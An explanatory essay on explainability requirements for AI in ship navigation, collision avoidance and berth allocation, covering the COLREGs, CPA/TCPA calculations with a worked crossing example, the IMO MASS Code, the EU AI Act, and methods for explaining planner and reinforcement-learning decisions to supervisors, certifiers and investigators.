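# Explainability protocols for AI in ship navigation, collision avoidance and berth allocation

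## How ships avoid collisions and who needs an explanation

Avoiding collisions at sea means noticing other ships early, judging which will come too close, and changing course or speed in good time. On most ships an officer on the bridge does this by eye and with radar, an electronic chart and AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. The officer must follow the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Software now does part of this work. A collision-avoidance system assesses the risk of collision and proposes or makes a change of course or speed.

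A ship that uses software for such work may count as a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code defines a MASS as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Even a cargo ship with a full crew can fall under the Code if software takes over a single function that the crew would otherwise perform.

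In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) expect automated collision avoidance to rely on human supervision for the foreseeable future. The supervisor watches the system and can intervene, either from the bridge or from a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) distinguish remote control, in which an operator at such a centre handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors the ship and steps in only when necessary.

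Ports also use decision software to allocate berths, which means assigning each arriving ship a place and a time at the quay. Giving one ship a good berth often makes another wait longer. A poor plan is more likely to waste time and money than to endanger anyone, and there are usually hours to dispute it. But a shipping line whose vessel has to wait at anchor still has reason to ask why.

An explainability protocol is a standing set of requirements for such software and the people around it. It is meant to ensure that anyone who needs to know why the software made a choice can find out.

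### From sensors to rudder

A collision-avoidance system works in five steps: it senses, tracks, assesses risk, plans and acts. An error at one step carries into the next. The IMO's MASS Code instead divides a control action into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and implementing. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same four stages, taken from a model of human information processing.

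A MASS uses radar and AIS for sensing, as a conventional ship does. Zhang and colleagues add day and night cameras, laser rangefinders, sound detectors and weather instruments, because a MASS needs a wider and more redundant set of sensors than a ship with a lookout on board. Tracking then merges the sensor data, a process called data fusion, into one list of nearby ships, each with an estimated position, course and speed. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of camera-centred sensing, treats these estimates as the input to every later step. If a fishing boat is missing from the list, later calculations will leave it out, and no explanation of those calculations, however detailed, will mention it.

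Risk assessment identifies the ships that pose a collision risk, usually by how close each will come and how soon. The same review describes how researchers refine this by fitting safety zones around a ship to data as probability distributions, and by including weather and sea state in risk models as well as geometry.

Most of the reasons for a ship's manoeuvre come from the planning step. Jose and colleagues describe a system that generates candidate trajectories for its own ship, predicts how the other ships will move, gives each candidate a penalty and picks the one with the lowest. The penalty is a sum of separate terms, including collision risk, violations of the COLREGs, and deviation from the planned course and speed. The planner in their experiments tries fixed offsets to the autopilot's course and speed, follows the best one for five seconds, and then starts over. It makes 180 plans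 in a quarter of an hour, which makes it harder to identify a single decision to explain. Other planners search differently. The one in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), for example, rules out velocities that would lead to a collision and optimises among those that remain.

Acting is simple because the autopilot just receives a new course and speed. On a supervised ship, the system first alerts the supervisor and proposes a trajectory, and the supervisor either approves it or takes over the ship.

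### Which ship gives way

The planner's COLREGs terms stand in for rules that people wrote for people. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), from the US agency that publishes nautical charts, gives the current text. The ones that matter most here are these:

- Rule 5: every ship keeps a proper lookout at all times, by sight, by hearing and by all other available means that suit the conditions.
- Rule 7: every ship uses all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and assumes that it does if there is any doubt or if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change.
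- Rule 8: a ship avoiding a collision acts positively, in ample time, and by a change large enough for the other ship to notice.
- Rule 14: two power-driven ships that meet head-on each turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
- Rule 15: when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead.
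- Rule 16: the ship that has to give way takes early and substantial action.
- Rule 17: the other, the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed, though it may act once the give-way ship is plainly failing to, and has to act when the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent the collision.

Rules 14 to 17 apply only to ships in sight of one another. In fog, when a ship has detected another by radar alone, Rule 19 applies instead. If there is a risk of collision, each ship must take avoiding action in ample time, and neither stands on. As far as possible, a ship must not turn to port for another ship forward of its beam (the line at right angles to its keel) unless it is overtaking that ship.

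The COLREGs contain few numbers. The U.S. Coast Guard, in its published answers to mariners' questions, confirms that the rules define no specific safe speed or passing distance. An officer can work with terms such as "ample time" and "substantial", but a programmer has to replace them with figures. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* lists interpreting the COLREGs and translating them into algorithms among the continuing difficulties of autonomous collision avoidance.

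### A crossing with fifteen minutes to go

The commonest of those figures concern the closest point of approach, or CPA: the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. The time left until then is the TCPA. Write **r** for the other ship's position relative to own ship (the ship that carries the system) and **v** for its velocity relative to own ship. After a time t the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. The square of that distance is a quadratic in t, and its minimum lies at

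TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

Putting this time back into the expression for the distance gives

CPA distance = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

In *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) give equivalent formulas that explicitly assume both ships hold a constant velocity. If the relative velocity is zero, the distance between the ships never changes and the TCPA is treated as zero. A negative TCPA means the closest approach has already passed, so a small CPA distance does not by itself signal a coming collision.

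Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, heads west at the same speed. Both are under power, on a clear day. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, **r** = (3, 3) and **v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). So **r**·**v** = −72 and |**v**|² = 288, and the TCPA is 72/288 of an hour, or 15 minutes. At that moment **r** + **v**·TCPA = (0, 0), so the CPA distance is zero and the ships will collide unless at least one changes course or speed.

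If another ship stays on a bearing of 045 degrees while its range shrinks from 4.2 miles, the steady bearing means there is a risk of collision under Rule 7 of the collision regulations (COLREGs). Since the other ship is to starboard, own ship gives way. A navigator with only a compass would reach this conclusion too.

It is less obvious how it should do so. The formulas give the following results for four choices, assuming for simplicity that any change takes effect at once.

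| Own ship's choice | TCPA | CPA distance | Where own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 15 min | 0 | collision |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 12 min | 1.1 nautical miles | astern of the other ship |
| Turn 30° to port | 20 min | 1.1 nautical miles | ahead of the other ship |
| Slow to 6 knots | 18 min | 1.3 nautical miles | astern of the other ship |

The two turns give exactly the same passing distance, and only Rule 15, which warns against crossing ahead, clearly separates them. Slowing down gives the largest passing distance, but most officers would probably not do it first. A loaded ship takes a long time to lose half its speed, so the 1.3-mile figure is too high, and the other ship would notice a turn more easily. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone may also be the most effective action where there is enough sea room. Even in this small example, the numbers on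 a collision-avoidance display are not enough to explain the choice of manoeuvre.

Delaying the starboard turn also reduces the passing distance, by about 135 metres per minute. Own ship passes 0.7 miles off if it turns after five minutes and 0.4 miles off if it turns after ten.

Part of that delay can be built into the planner. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* reacts only to ships whose TCPA and CPA distance have fallen below preset thresholds. With a TCPA threshold of 12 minutes, such a planner would ignore the crossing ship for the first three minutes, and the same turn would then gain 0.9 miles instead of 1.1. The COLREGs don't specify a threshold, so the designer chooses one, and nobody on the bridge can work it out from the ship's behaviour.

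Sensors also leave some uncertainty about the other ship's position and motion. Dietrich and colleagues show that expressing this uncertainty as separately calculated ranges, such as a TCPA of 13 to 17 minutes and a CPA distance of up to half a mile, loses the link between the two quantities. Without that link, the ranges lack the information needed to tell whether a given velocity leads to a collision.

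### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means showing what a system perceives, what it is doing and what it will do next. An explanation is an account of why the system chose one action over another. Jose and colleagues make roughly this distinction, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, but van de Merwe and colleagues count the reasons for an action as part of transparency. In the MASS Code, IMO recommends that software be transparent and explainable, but its list of definitions includes neither term.

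The narrower usage is worth keeping because a system can be transparent without explaining its choices. For example, a screen is transparent if it shows the crossing ship, a TCPA of 15 minutes and a dotted line bending 30 degrees to starboard. But a supervisor who would have slowed down cannot tell from this display whether the system evaluated slowing, or what counted against that option. Answering this requires a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen action with a named alternative.

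If the same two ships met on the same courses in fog and could not see each other, own ship might well make the same turn to starboard, and the dotted line on the screen would look identical. The explanation "Rule 15, the other ship is to starboard" would be sound on a clear day but false in fog, because Rule 15 does not apply when the ships cannot see each other. Even on a clear day, the rule might not be the reason for the turn, since the planner's collision-risk term could have produced it alone. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reports what determined the output, and fluent wording is no evidence of it.

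### Who asks, and how long they have

The supervisor has to decide whether to let the manoeuvre go ahead. In the crossing encounter they have at most 15 minutes, but at 135 metres a minute they shouldn't spend that time reading. In crowded water or at higher speed, they may have only seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest an order for presenting information that suits these time limits. Supervisors probably need the system's decision and planned action first, then the analysis behind it, and finally the raw sensor inputs if they want the full picture.

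A certifier, who works for the state where the ship is registered or for an organisation that the state recognises, has months to judge whether the system will behave acceptably in all the encounters it is likely to meet. Much of the evidence comes from testing, which does not require anyone to understand the software. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer several simulated ships to provoke a collision with a ship controlled by a collision-avoidance system. They treated that system as a black box, one whose workings are unknown, too complex to reason about, or hidden to protect a supplier's secrets. Such a search can find failures but, as they point out, it cannot prove that none remain. It also does not explain why a collision happened. To judge whether a failure is a one-off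 or a sign of a wider problem, the certifier needs an account of the design: which sensors feed the tracker, what the thresholds are, and how the planner weighs safety against schedule.

The auditor periodically checks whether the system on board is still the one the certifier approved, and whether the crew or remote operators use it as the documents describe. A supplier's update might, for example, put slightly more weight on keeping to the planned course, so that the ship makes slightly later and smaller turns than before. The auditor could not detect this change from a single encounter, but might from a year of them. The auditor therefore needs explanations from many encounters, in a form that allows comparison.

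For an accident investigator, the outcome is fixed and time is less pressing, but the evidence is limited to the records that were kept. The investigator needs to know what the system tracked and proposed, what appeared on the supervisor's screen, and what the supervisor did. An explanation that engineers generate afterwards, perhaps from a newer version of the software, may differ from anything the system computed on the day.

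These needs conflict because a supervisor with a ship closing at 17 knots has time only for a one-line reason, while an investigator needs the detail of a full log.

### What a protocol can combine

No single measure serves all four people, so a protocol normally combines several. Documentation covers the design papers that a certifier reads and the decision records that an investigator needs. A decision record contains the inputs, software state, output and human response for one decision. Human control means that a supervisor can understand what the system proposes and can override it, which means taking over a function under autonomous or remote operation.

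Fallback covers what happens when the system or the ship leaves its limits. The operational envelope is the set of conditions and capabilities in which the whole ship can operate safely. When the ship cannot stay inside that envelope, it enters a predefined fallback state. An explanation is of little use during fallback. If own ship's tracker fails ten minutes into the crossing encounter, the other ship is 1.4 miles away and five minutes are left, so the outcome depends on whether somebody has already worked out what the ship should do.

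Finally, periodic audits check that the documents still match the software, that supervisors can take over in practice, and that the fallback works when someone tries it. Audits depend heavily on documentation because, without decision records, an auditor can inspect the equipment and interview the crew but cannot tell whether past explanations were true.

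## What current rules require, and of whom

IMO's MASS Code contains some version of all these measures, but it is not binding by itself. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code and only invited governments to give effect to it. Its provisions are written with "should", in a form meant to make it easier to turn them into mandatory rules later. Until then, a flag state (the state where a ship is registered) can still make compliance a condition of approving a particular ship, and the recommendations would then work much like requirements for that ship's owner.

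### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. The ships must be of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, including ferries, or high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

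Even a large cargo ship with an autonomous function comes under the Code only if its flag state judges that complying with the existing rules would be impracticable, or that those rules are not enough.

It is less clear whether the Code covers software that only advises an officer. The Code defines equipment as autonomous if it can determine a control action without human intervention, and it counts analysing information as a control action. Read literally, this definition would cover much ordinary bridge equipment. The preamble prevents this by requiring that the technology augment or replace functions the crew would otherwise perform; enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. A system that proposes a turn and waits for the officer's approval arguably augments the crew's work, so a flag state could decide either way.

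### When the rules may become binding

IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding Code by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Before adoption, it plans an experience-building phase to collect data on how the voluntary Code works, which it will use to draft the binding one. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and wanted to delay entry into force to 2036. The working group kept the dates but conceded that 2032 was ambitious and that the 2030 target might need to be reviewed.

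The experience-building phase does not have a framework yet. The working group that finished the Code ran out of time to discuss one, so the committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). At the start of December, the committee had not yet decided what governments and companies will report.

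That decision could matter a good deal for explainability. The draft instructions for the session include a reporting template with set data fields. If one of those fields records explanations that supervisors found wrong or useless, IMO will have some evidence about explainability when it drafts the binding text. A template that only counts accidents and equipment failures would not provide that evidence. IMO has also deferred to this phase a Saudi Arabian proposal to include human–automation interaction in the Code.

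### What "explainable" could mean

The Code deals with explanations mainly in paragraph 10.4 of its Part II (II/10.4). IMO recommends there that software be transparent and explainable throughout its working life and for "all decision-making processes", so that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. Auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation should support this understanding.

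Neither word is among the 44 terms in the definitions chapter. For terms it does not define, the Code uses the definitions in SOLAS, which are unlikely to help because SOLAS was drafted in 1974.

On a modest reading, II/10.4 means that the people who run and approve the ship should know how the system works and how its makers built it. A more demanding reading is that every decision should come with an explanation of why the system made it. The difference is large for a supervisor, who could be thoroughly trained in how a planner works and still not know why it has just proposed a turn.

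The sentence about personnel is better read as referring to general understanding, because people can study technology, development processes and documentation before the ship sails. It appears almost word for word in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which has no connection to shipping. There it comes under the heading "Traceable" and concerns how the Department develops and deploys AI, with no mention of individual decisions. Other parts of the Code's software chapter also resemble the Department's list, including the passages on well-defined uses, testing across the whole life cycle and unintended bias. This overlap suggests a common origin but does not prove that IMO's drafters worked from the American text.

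However, the opening sentence of II/10.4 has no counterpart in the Department's list, and it is the best support for the demanding reading. A design document can explain software as it stood at approval, but the recommendation covers every stage of operational life and all decision-making processes. Elsewhere in Part II, IMO recommends that crew and remote operators be able to interpret a system's outputs and, as appropriate, verify its decisions, and it is hard to verify a decision without knowing some of the reasons for it.

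However, "decision-making process" could mean the planner's general method, which a manual can describe, rather than its reasons for a particular decision. Paragraph 16.4.3 of Part III of the Code, which covers collision avoidance, does not mention reasons, so a ship could meet it with a planner that never explains its decisions. Under that paragraph, decisions to alter course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits. Any action should be based on an assessment of the risk and should not create another intolerable danger.

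IMO probably did consider what people need to see. A voyage plan drawn up by software should appear in a form the master can approve. The results of the system's analysis of its surroundings should be accessible "as necessary". An audible alert should direct the operator to a display that can show, on request, at least the cause of the alert. This last provision comes closest to requiring an explanation of a particular event, but it calls only for the cause of an alarm ("dangerous target, 045 degrees"), not the reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another.

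On balance, the text fits general understanding better than an account of each decision. The introduction to the software chapter supports this reading, since it allows flag states to use software quality assurance standards when they consider these principles during approval. Such standards mostly concern how a company builds and tests software. But the wording is loose enough that a flag state could cite II/10.4 to ask for an account of each decision.

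Paragraph II/9.13, a single sentence, recommends maintaining transparency in system design, for both operations and decision-making processes. It extends the principle from software to whole systems, including sensors and controls, but does not mention explainability. A display showing the tracked ships and the planned course might satisfy it without giving any reasons. An annex on approval uses "transparency" in another sense, to mean the applicant's openness towards the flag state during testing.

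### What a supplier would have to deliver

Take the crossing encounter again, and suppose that the software proposes the 30-degree turn to starboard.

If general understanding is enough, the supplier delivers documents and training. The documents would contain the account of the design that a certifier needs, the source of the data for any trained component, and the conditions in which the system performs badly. The supplier would revise them with each software update. A supervisor who had studied them would know that the planner considers slowing down as well as turning, but not how slowing down had scored in a particular case.

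If each decision needs an account, the software has to produce it while the ship is under way, so documents are not enough. For the crossing, the account might be that slowing to 6 knots would also have kept the ships apart but would have been harder for the other ship to notice. The supplier would need to record the alternatives the planner evaluated, present them in a form a person can read in seconds, and test whether the account accurately reflects the calculation.

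The supplier would also need to settle what counts as a decision, since nobody wants a new explanation every five seconds from a planner like the one Jose and colleagues describe. Giving an explanation only when the proposed manoeuvre changes would be a sensible compromise, but the Code contains no such rule. Some suppliers will also object that detailed explanations of many encounters could show a competitor how the planner compares possible manoeuvres.

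II/10.4 does not specify who should do this work. The next paragraph, on accountability, covers entities that develop, deploy or operate software, and states that the software should be traceable to them. During approval, the "submitter", the entity that asks the flag state to approve the ship, provides the documents. IMO's list of documents includes a risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, and test reports, but no specification of what the system will explain or to whom. The flag state may ask for more. If it does, the requirement would probably reach a software supplier that is not the submitter through a clause in its contract with the shipyard or owner. An owner who forgets to include that clause may find it expensive to add later.

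### Whether a supervised system can be autonomous

The IMO recommends human oversight and control of every MASS. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft of the Code that this seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice if people always have to be able to step in, and sees the recommended minimum manning as a further reason for doubt.

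The adopted Code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) uses "autonomous" for processes or equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. People may still supervise them. A ship can qualify as a MASS with varying degrees of independence from people, and the Code applies function by function. An ordinary autopilot similarly holds a course without help while the officer remains free to take the wheel. The Code also allows remote operators to fill posts, so the people needed to meet a minimum manning requirement do not have to be on the ship.

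But Friedman has a point about practice. Under paragraph II/8.7.2, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task, because operation without any human interaction has limitations. Taken literally, this leaves little room for a system that acts faster than a person can follow. It also strengthens the case for explaining individual decisions, since someone who takes over halfway through a turn needs to know what the turn was meant to avoid.

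Friedman also asks whether a remote operations centre could run without people. The Code's definition of an agent includes software that supervises control actions, so one program might well supervise another. Every MASS should nevertheless have a human master, on board or ashore, who might still ask for an explanation however many programs are involved.

### The EU and national rules

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires, among other things, that users be able to interpret the output of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The version adopted in 2024 applies its requirements for high-risk systems to marine equipment only indirectly, as it does for aircraft and cars. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes technical specifications under the EU's marine equipment law. Any duty to make navigation software interpretable would therefore start on the date set in such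 a specification, regardless of the date the Act sets for other high-risk systems.

Port software can also be high-risk if its use appears on a separate list in the Act. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not mention ports or sea traffic. The high-risk duties would therefore not normally apply to a program that only assigns ships to berths. The EU has since amended the Act, so a supplier should check the current text before relying on this conclusion.

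National rules matter most for the craft that the MASS Code leaves out. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Workboat Code regulates commercial vessels under 24 metres long, most of them far below 500 gross tonnage. Its third edition, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. As its title suggests, the annex is mainly about craft that a person controls from elsewhere. Because that person chooses the manoeuvres, there is less need for explanations of the software's output.

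The U.S. Coast Guard presents the MASS Code as a way to gain experience before a mandatory framework is in place. Its August 2026 notice states that it does not replace formal regulations, so the notice alone does not require American shipowners to explain anything. Coastal states may add their own conditions. During the IMO debate, one delegation reiterated its state's right to regulate the entry of MASS into its waters.

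Of the three uses, current rules cover berth allocation least. The MASS Code covers only the ship and its remote operations centre, so it does not apply to a port's planning software, and neither will the binding version if it keeps the same scope. Neither the Code nor the 2024 text of the AI Act gives a shipping line the right to know why its vessel is waiting at anchor. Unless national law grants this right, it would have to come from the line's contract with the terminal.

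## How a collision-avoidance manoeuvre can be explained

A flag state or a contract can require reasons for a manoeuvre, but the supplier can provide them only if the software contains something a person would recognise as a reason. A planner that scores candidate manoeuvres usually contains such reasons, because it adds up penalties that its designers chose and named. A learned policy is a neural network that turns data about the ship and its surroundings into a rudder angle or a course. Its output depends on many thousands of numbers that a person usually cannot recognise as reasons, so its designers have to change the network's structure or build a second model beside it before anyone can identify a reason.

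### From penalties to a sentence

The planner that Jose and colleagues use gives every candidate trajectory τ in a traffic situation S a total cost

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

and proposes the one with the lowest, τ*. The sum runs over seven separate costs f:

- the risk of collision with other ships
- breaches of the COLREGs
- a related cost for transitions between manoeuvres
- departure from the autopilot's speed
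- departure from the autopilot's course
- change from the previous speed
- change from the previous course

The method explains τ* by comparing it with the autopilot's original route and with one alternative that has a simple characteristic a navigator might have in mind, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. Many candidates share each characteristic, so the method selects the one with the lowest total cost. If the characteristic is a port turn, for example, the supervisor sees the best port turn the planner could find. This is a sensible safeguard, because almost any proposal looks good next to a poor alternative.

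The method then finds the costs on which the proposal beats the alternative τ', meaning those with f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ'). At least one such cost must exist if the proposal's total is lower. The method picks the one with the largest gap. A gap of, say, 40 penalty units would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software replaces it with a quantity that navigators use: the CPA distance for collision risk, the rule number for a breach of the COLREGs, or the change of course or speed for a departure from the plan. A fixed text template turns the result into one sentence, which appears on the screen beside the manoeuvre.

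Someone who has to approve a manoeuvre needs the explanation before the turn begins. The software therefore simulates the encounter forward in five-second steps, rerunning the planner at each step, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It explains that future decision while the ship is still holding its course.

### Why starboard and not port

In the crossing encounter, the system proposes a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. The table lists the manoeuvres from that encounter with invented penalty values, and omits three of the seven penalties to keep the sums short.

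| Penalty | 30° to starboard | 30° to port | Slow to 6 knots | Hold course and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| COLREGs | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Departure from course | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure from speed | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 55 | 33 | 140 |

If the supervisor asks why the ship should not turn to port, the screen shows Rule 15 of the COLREGs as the reason. The method selects the COLREGs penalty as the explanation because only that penalty differs between the two options, while the passing distance is about 1.1 nautical miles either way.

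A supervisor needs the same answer. Both turns take own ship across the other ship's track after about 17 minutes, but the starboard turn crosses 2.2 miles behind the other ship and the port turn 1.3 miles in front of it. The passing distances are also equal only if the other ship makes exactly 12 knots. At 15 knots, the starboard turn would give a passing distance of 1.4 miles and the port turn 0.3 miles.

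In the comparison with slowing down, the largest gap is instead the 30 units for departing from the planned speed, so the sentence on the screen would be about keeping speed. A ship's officer would probably give another reason, that the other ship notices a turn sooner than a change of speed. A supplier might be tempted to display the officer's reason because it sounds more seamanlike, but that explanation would be false because this planner has no term for how soon the other ship notices a manoeuvre.

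The explanation also leaves out the larger passing distance that slowing down would give, because the method drops every criterion on which the proposal does worse. For someone deciding whether to agree to a proposal, the best argument against it is at least as useful as the best argument for it. The planner has already computed both, so a protocol could reasonably require the explanation to include them.

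An explanation that cites "Rule 15" also needs care, because it refers to a programmer's version of the rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), for example, expresses the give-way duty as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and by when. If an encounter persists, the give-way ship must manoeuvre within a fixed time, and the two ships must be off their collision course within a period based on twice that time. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a proposal back to the COLREGs, which is good advice as long as the supplier's documents also give the formula behind each rule number.

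A designer can hide a rule by accident. For example, the designer could discourage port turns by penalising them more heavily in the course-departure cost. The ship would behave in much the same way, but the largest gap would be in that cost, so the screen would show a smaller course penalty when it should show Rule 15. The quality of these explanations therefore depends on decisions the designer makes long before work on the display begins.

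### What four officers thought

Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced mariners who held or had held management-level deck officer certificates. In a session of 30 to 45 minutes, each officer watched four videos of simulated encounters. Own ship, a nimble eight-metre boat in calm water, met one other ship in two of the videos, once head-on and once crossing. In the third it met two ships head-on, and in the fourth it met two crossing ships and had to give way to one and stand on for the other. The officers could pause and rewind, and after each video they accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions and discussed them.

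Participants liked the explanations overall, found them useful for understanding the system's reasoning and welcomed having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The display lacked tools a navigator normally has, such as a full electronic chart, radar plotting and a camera view. Their ratings also suggested a higher workload for the supervisor, probably because there was more to read.

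All four officers accepted the proposal in both single-ship encounters, and three accepted it when two ships were crossing. Three declined it when two ships approached head-on. They wanted to radio the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre, which would have broken a COLREGs rule. The explanation was unlikely to change their minds, because none of the planner's candidate manoeuvres begins with a radio call.

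The case for explanations in busier traffic rests on the officers' comments. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the drawn trajectory was clear enough. Another thought explanations could help when several ships were nearby and might even shorten reaction times. One officer also said the comparison helped them accept the proposal in the double head-on encounter. These comments are plausible and come from people who know the job, but nobody measured a gain. The study had no trials without explanations, so it cannot show whether they changed any decisions, and the officers were under no real time pressure. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty.

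I would put more weight on the practical comments than on the ratings. The researchers had picked the alternative, but three of the four officers wanted to choose it themselves. One officer thought slower speeds were a poor choice because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Another expected the comparison to help more on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a bad choice. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. Showing them on request would fit most of these comments and spare the supervisor some reading in easy encounters.

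### Danger and attention in a learned policy

Weighing costs by hand becomes harder as traffic gets denser, because experts disagree about what to do in congested water. This is one reason researchers turn to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a form of it with two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor sets the rudder based on the situation. The critic estimates the Q-value of that action, which is the total future reward expected from it, and the actor learns to choose actions with higher Q-values.

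The reward rises when the ship heads towards its waypoint and falls when another ship enters a zone around it. For the simulated ship, which is 340 metres long, this zone reaches about 2.2 kilometres ahead and 1.1 kilometres to starboard, but only half a kilometre to port and astern.

An ordinary critic produces one Q-value for the whole situation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split theirs into a part for the waypoint and a part for each other ship:

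Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

Each part of the critic receives only data about its own ship or waypoint, such as relative position, relative speed, CPA distance and TCPA. A low value for one ship therefore means that the critic predicts trouble from that ship. Yoshioka and Hashimoto treat this low value as the danger the system perceives.

Danger alone does not reveal which ship a turn is meant to avoid. For this they added an attention mechanism to the actor, which gives each other ship a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the weights to average the data about the ships. The weights always add up to 1, so some ship gets attention even when none matters. In one test, an overtaking ship received nearly all of it after every risk of collision had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiplied the two quantities:

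intention for a ship = danger value × attention

They trained the system for 10 million steps, with up to six other ships placed at random, and then plotted its behaviour in several simulated encounters. No other ship entered the zone in these tests. In the encounter they analyse most closely, the system's attention went first to a ship on the left, then to one crossing from the right, and finally to the overtaking ship.

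They also compared the Q-value of each action with the Q-value of going straight ahead, which amounts to a contrastive explanation with "hold course" as the alternative. Ten minutes into the encounter, the ship turned right and the collision-avoidance part of the Q-value rose. Two and a half minutes later, it turned left. The waypoint part now rose and the avoidance part fell, which could help a supervisor see that the ship was returning to its route despite some added danger.

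But the two measures of intention disagreed for part of the encounter, between 200 and 500 seconds. Both came from inside the same system and concerned the same manoeuvres, and the experiment does not show which was right. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that comparing Q-values may not reveal the system's actual intention, and they leave further evaluation with experts to future work.

The journal version of February 2025 changed the formula. Osaka Metropolitan University's *船舶同士の衝突を回避する自動運転システムを開発* (2025) now defines intention as attention multiplied by the change in danger caused by the chosen action. Yoshioka's poster, *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発*, calculates this change as the difference between the ship's Q-value under the chosen action and its Q-value under the worst available one. In the poster's example, the system rates both a crossing ship and an oncoming ship as dangerous, but the new measure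 attributes the starboard turn to the crossing ship. This is an improvement because a turn may not reduce the danger from every ship rated as dangerous. The poster still lists an assessment by seafarers as future work.

Neither formula allows a manoeuvre to be explained by citing "Rule 15", because the reward contains no term for the COLREGs. The larger zone ahead and to starboard may well teach the ship to turn the way the rules require, but the explanation for the turn would then be the shape of the zone. Other learned systems offer even less to cite. AlphaGalileo's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* describes one that learned from real ship-handling data. It picked up the local custom of keeping right in the Akashi Kaikyo traffic route without being programmed to do so. But because nobody set a balance between safety, efficiency and traffic rules, it has no separate terms for them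 to show on a screen.

### Explaining a policy from outside

Engineers can study how a policy's output depends on its input even if the policy has no built-in explanations. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour near one situation, and SHAP, which divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing winnings among players. Both work by altering the inputs and measuring how the output changes.

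Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, point to two problems with using SHAP on a ship. The method needs a lot of computation, which makes it hard to run in real time. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which they rarely are on a moving vessel. In the crossing encounter, for example, changing the TCPA from 15 minutes to 40 without changing either ship's position or velocity would describe an impossible situation. The policy would still produce a rudder angle for it, and the explanation would partly rest on that angle.

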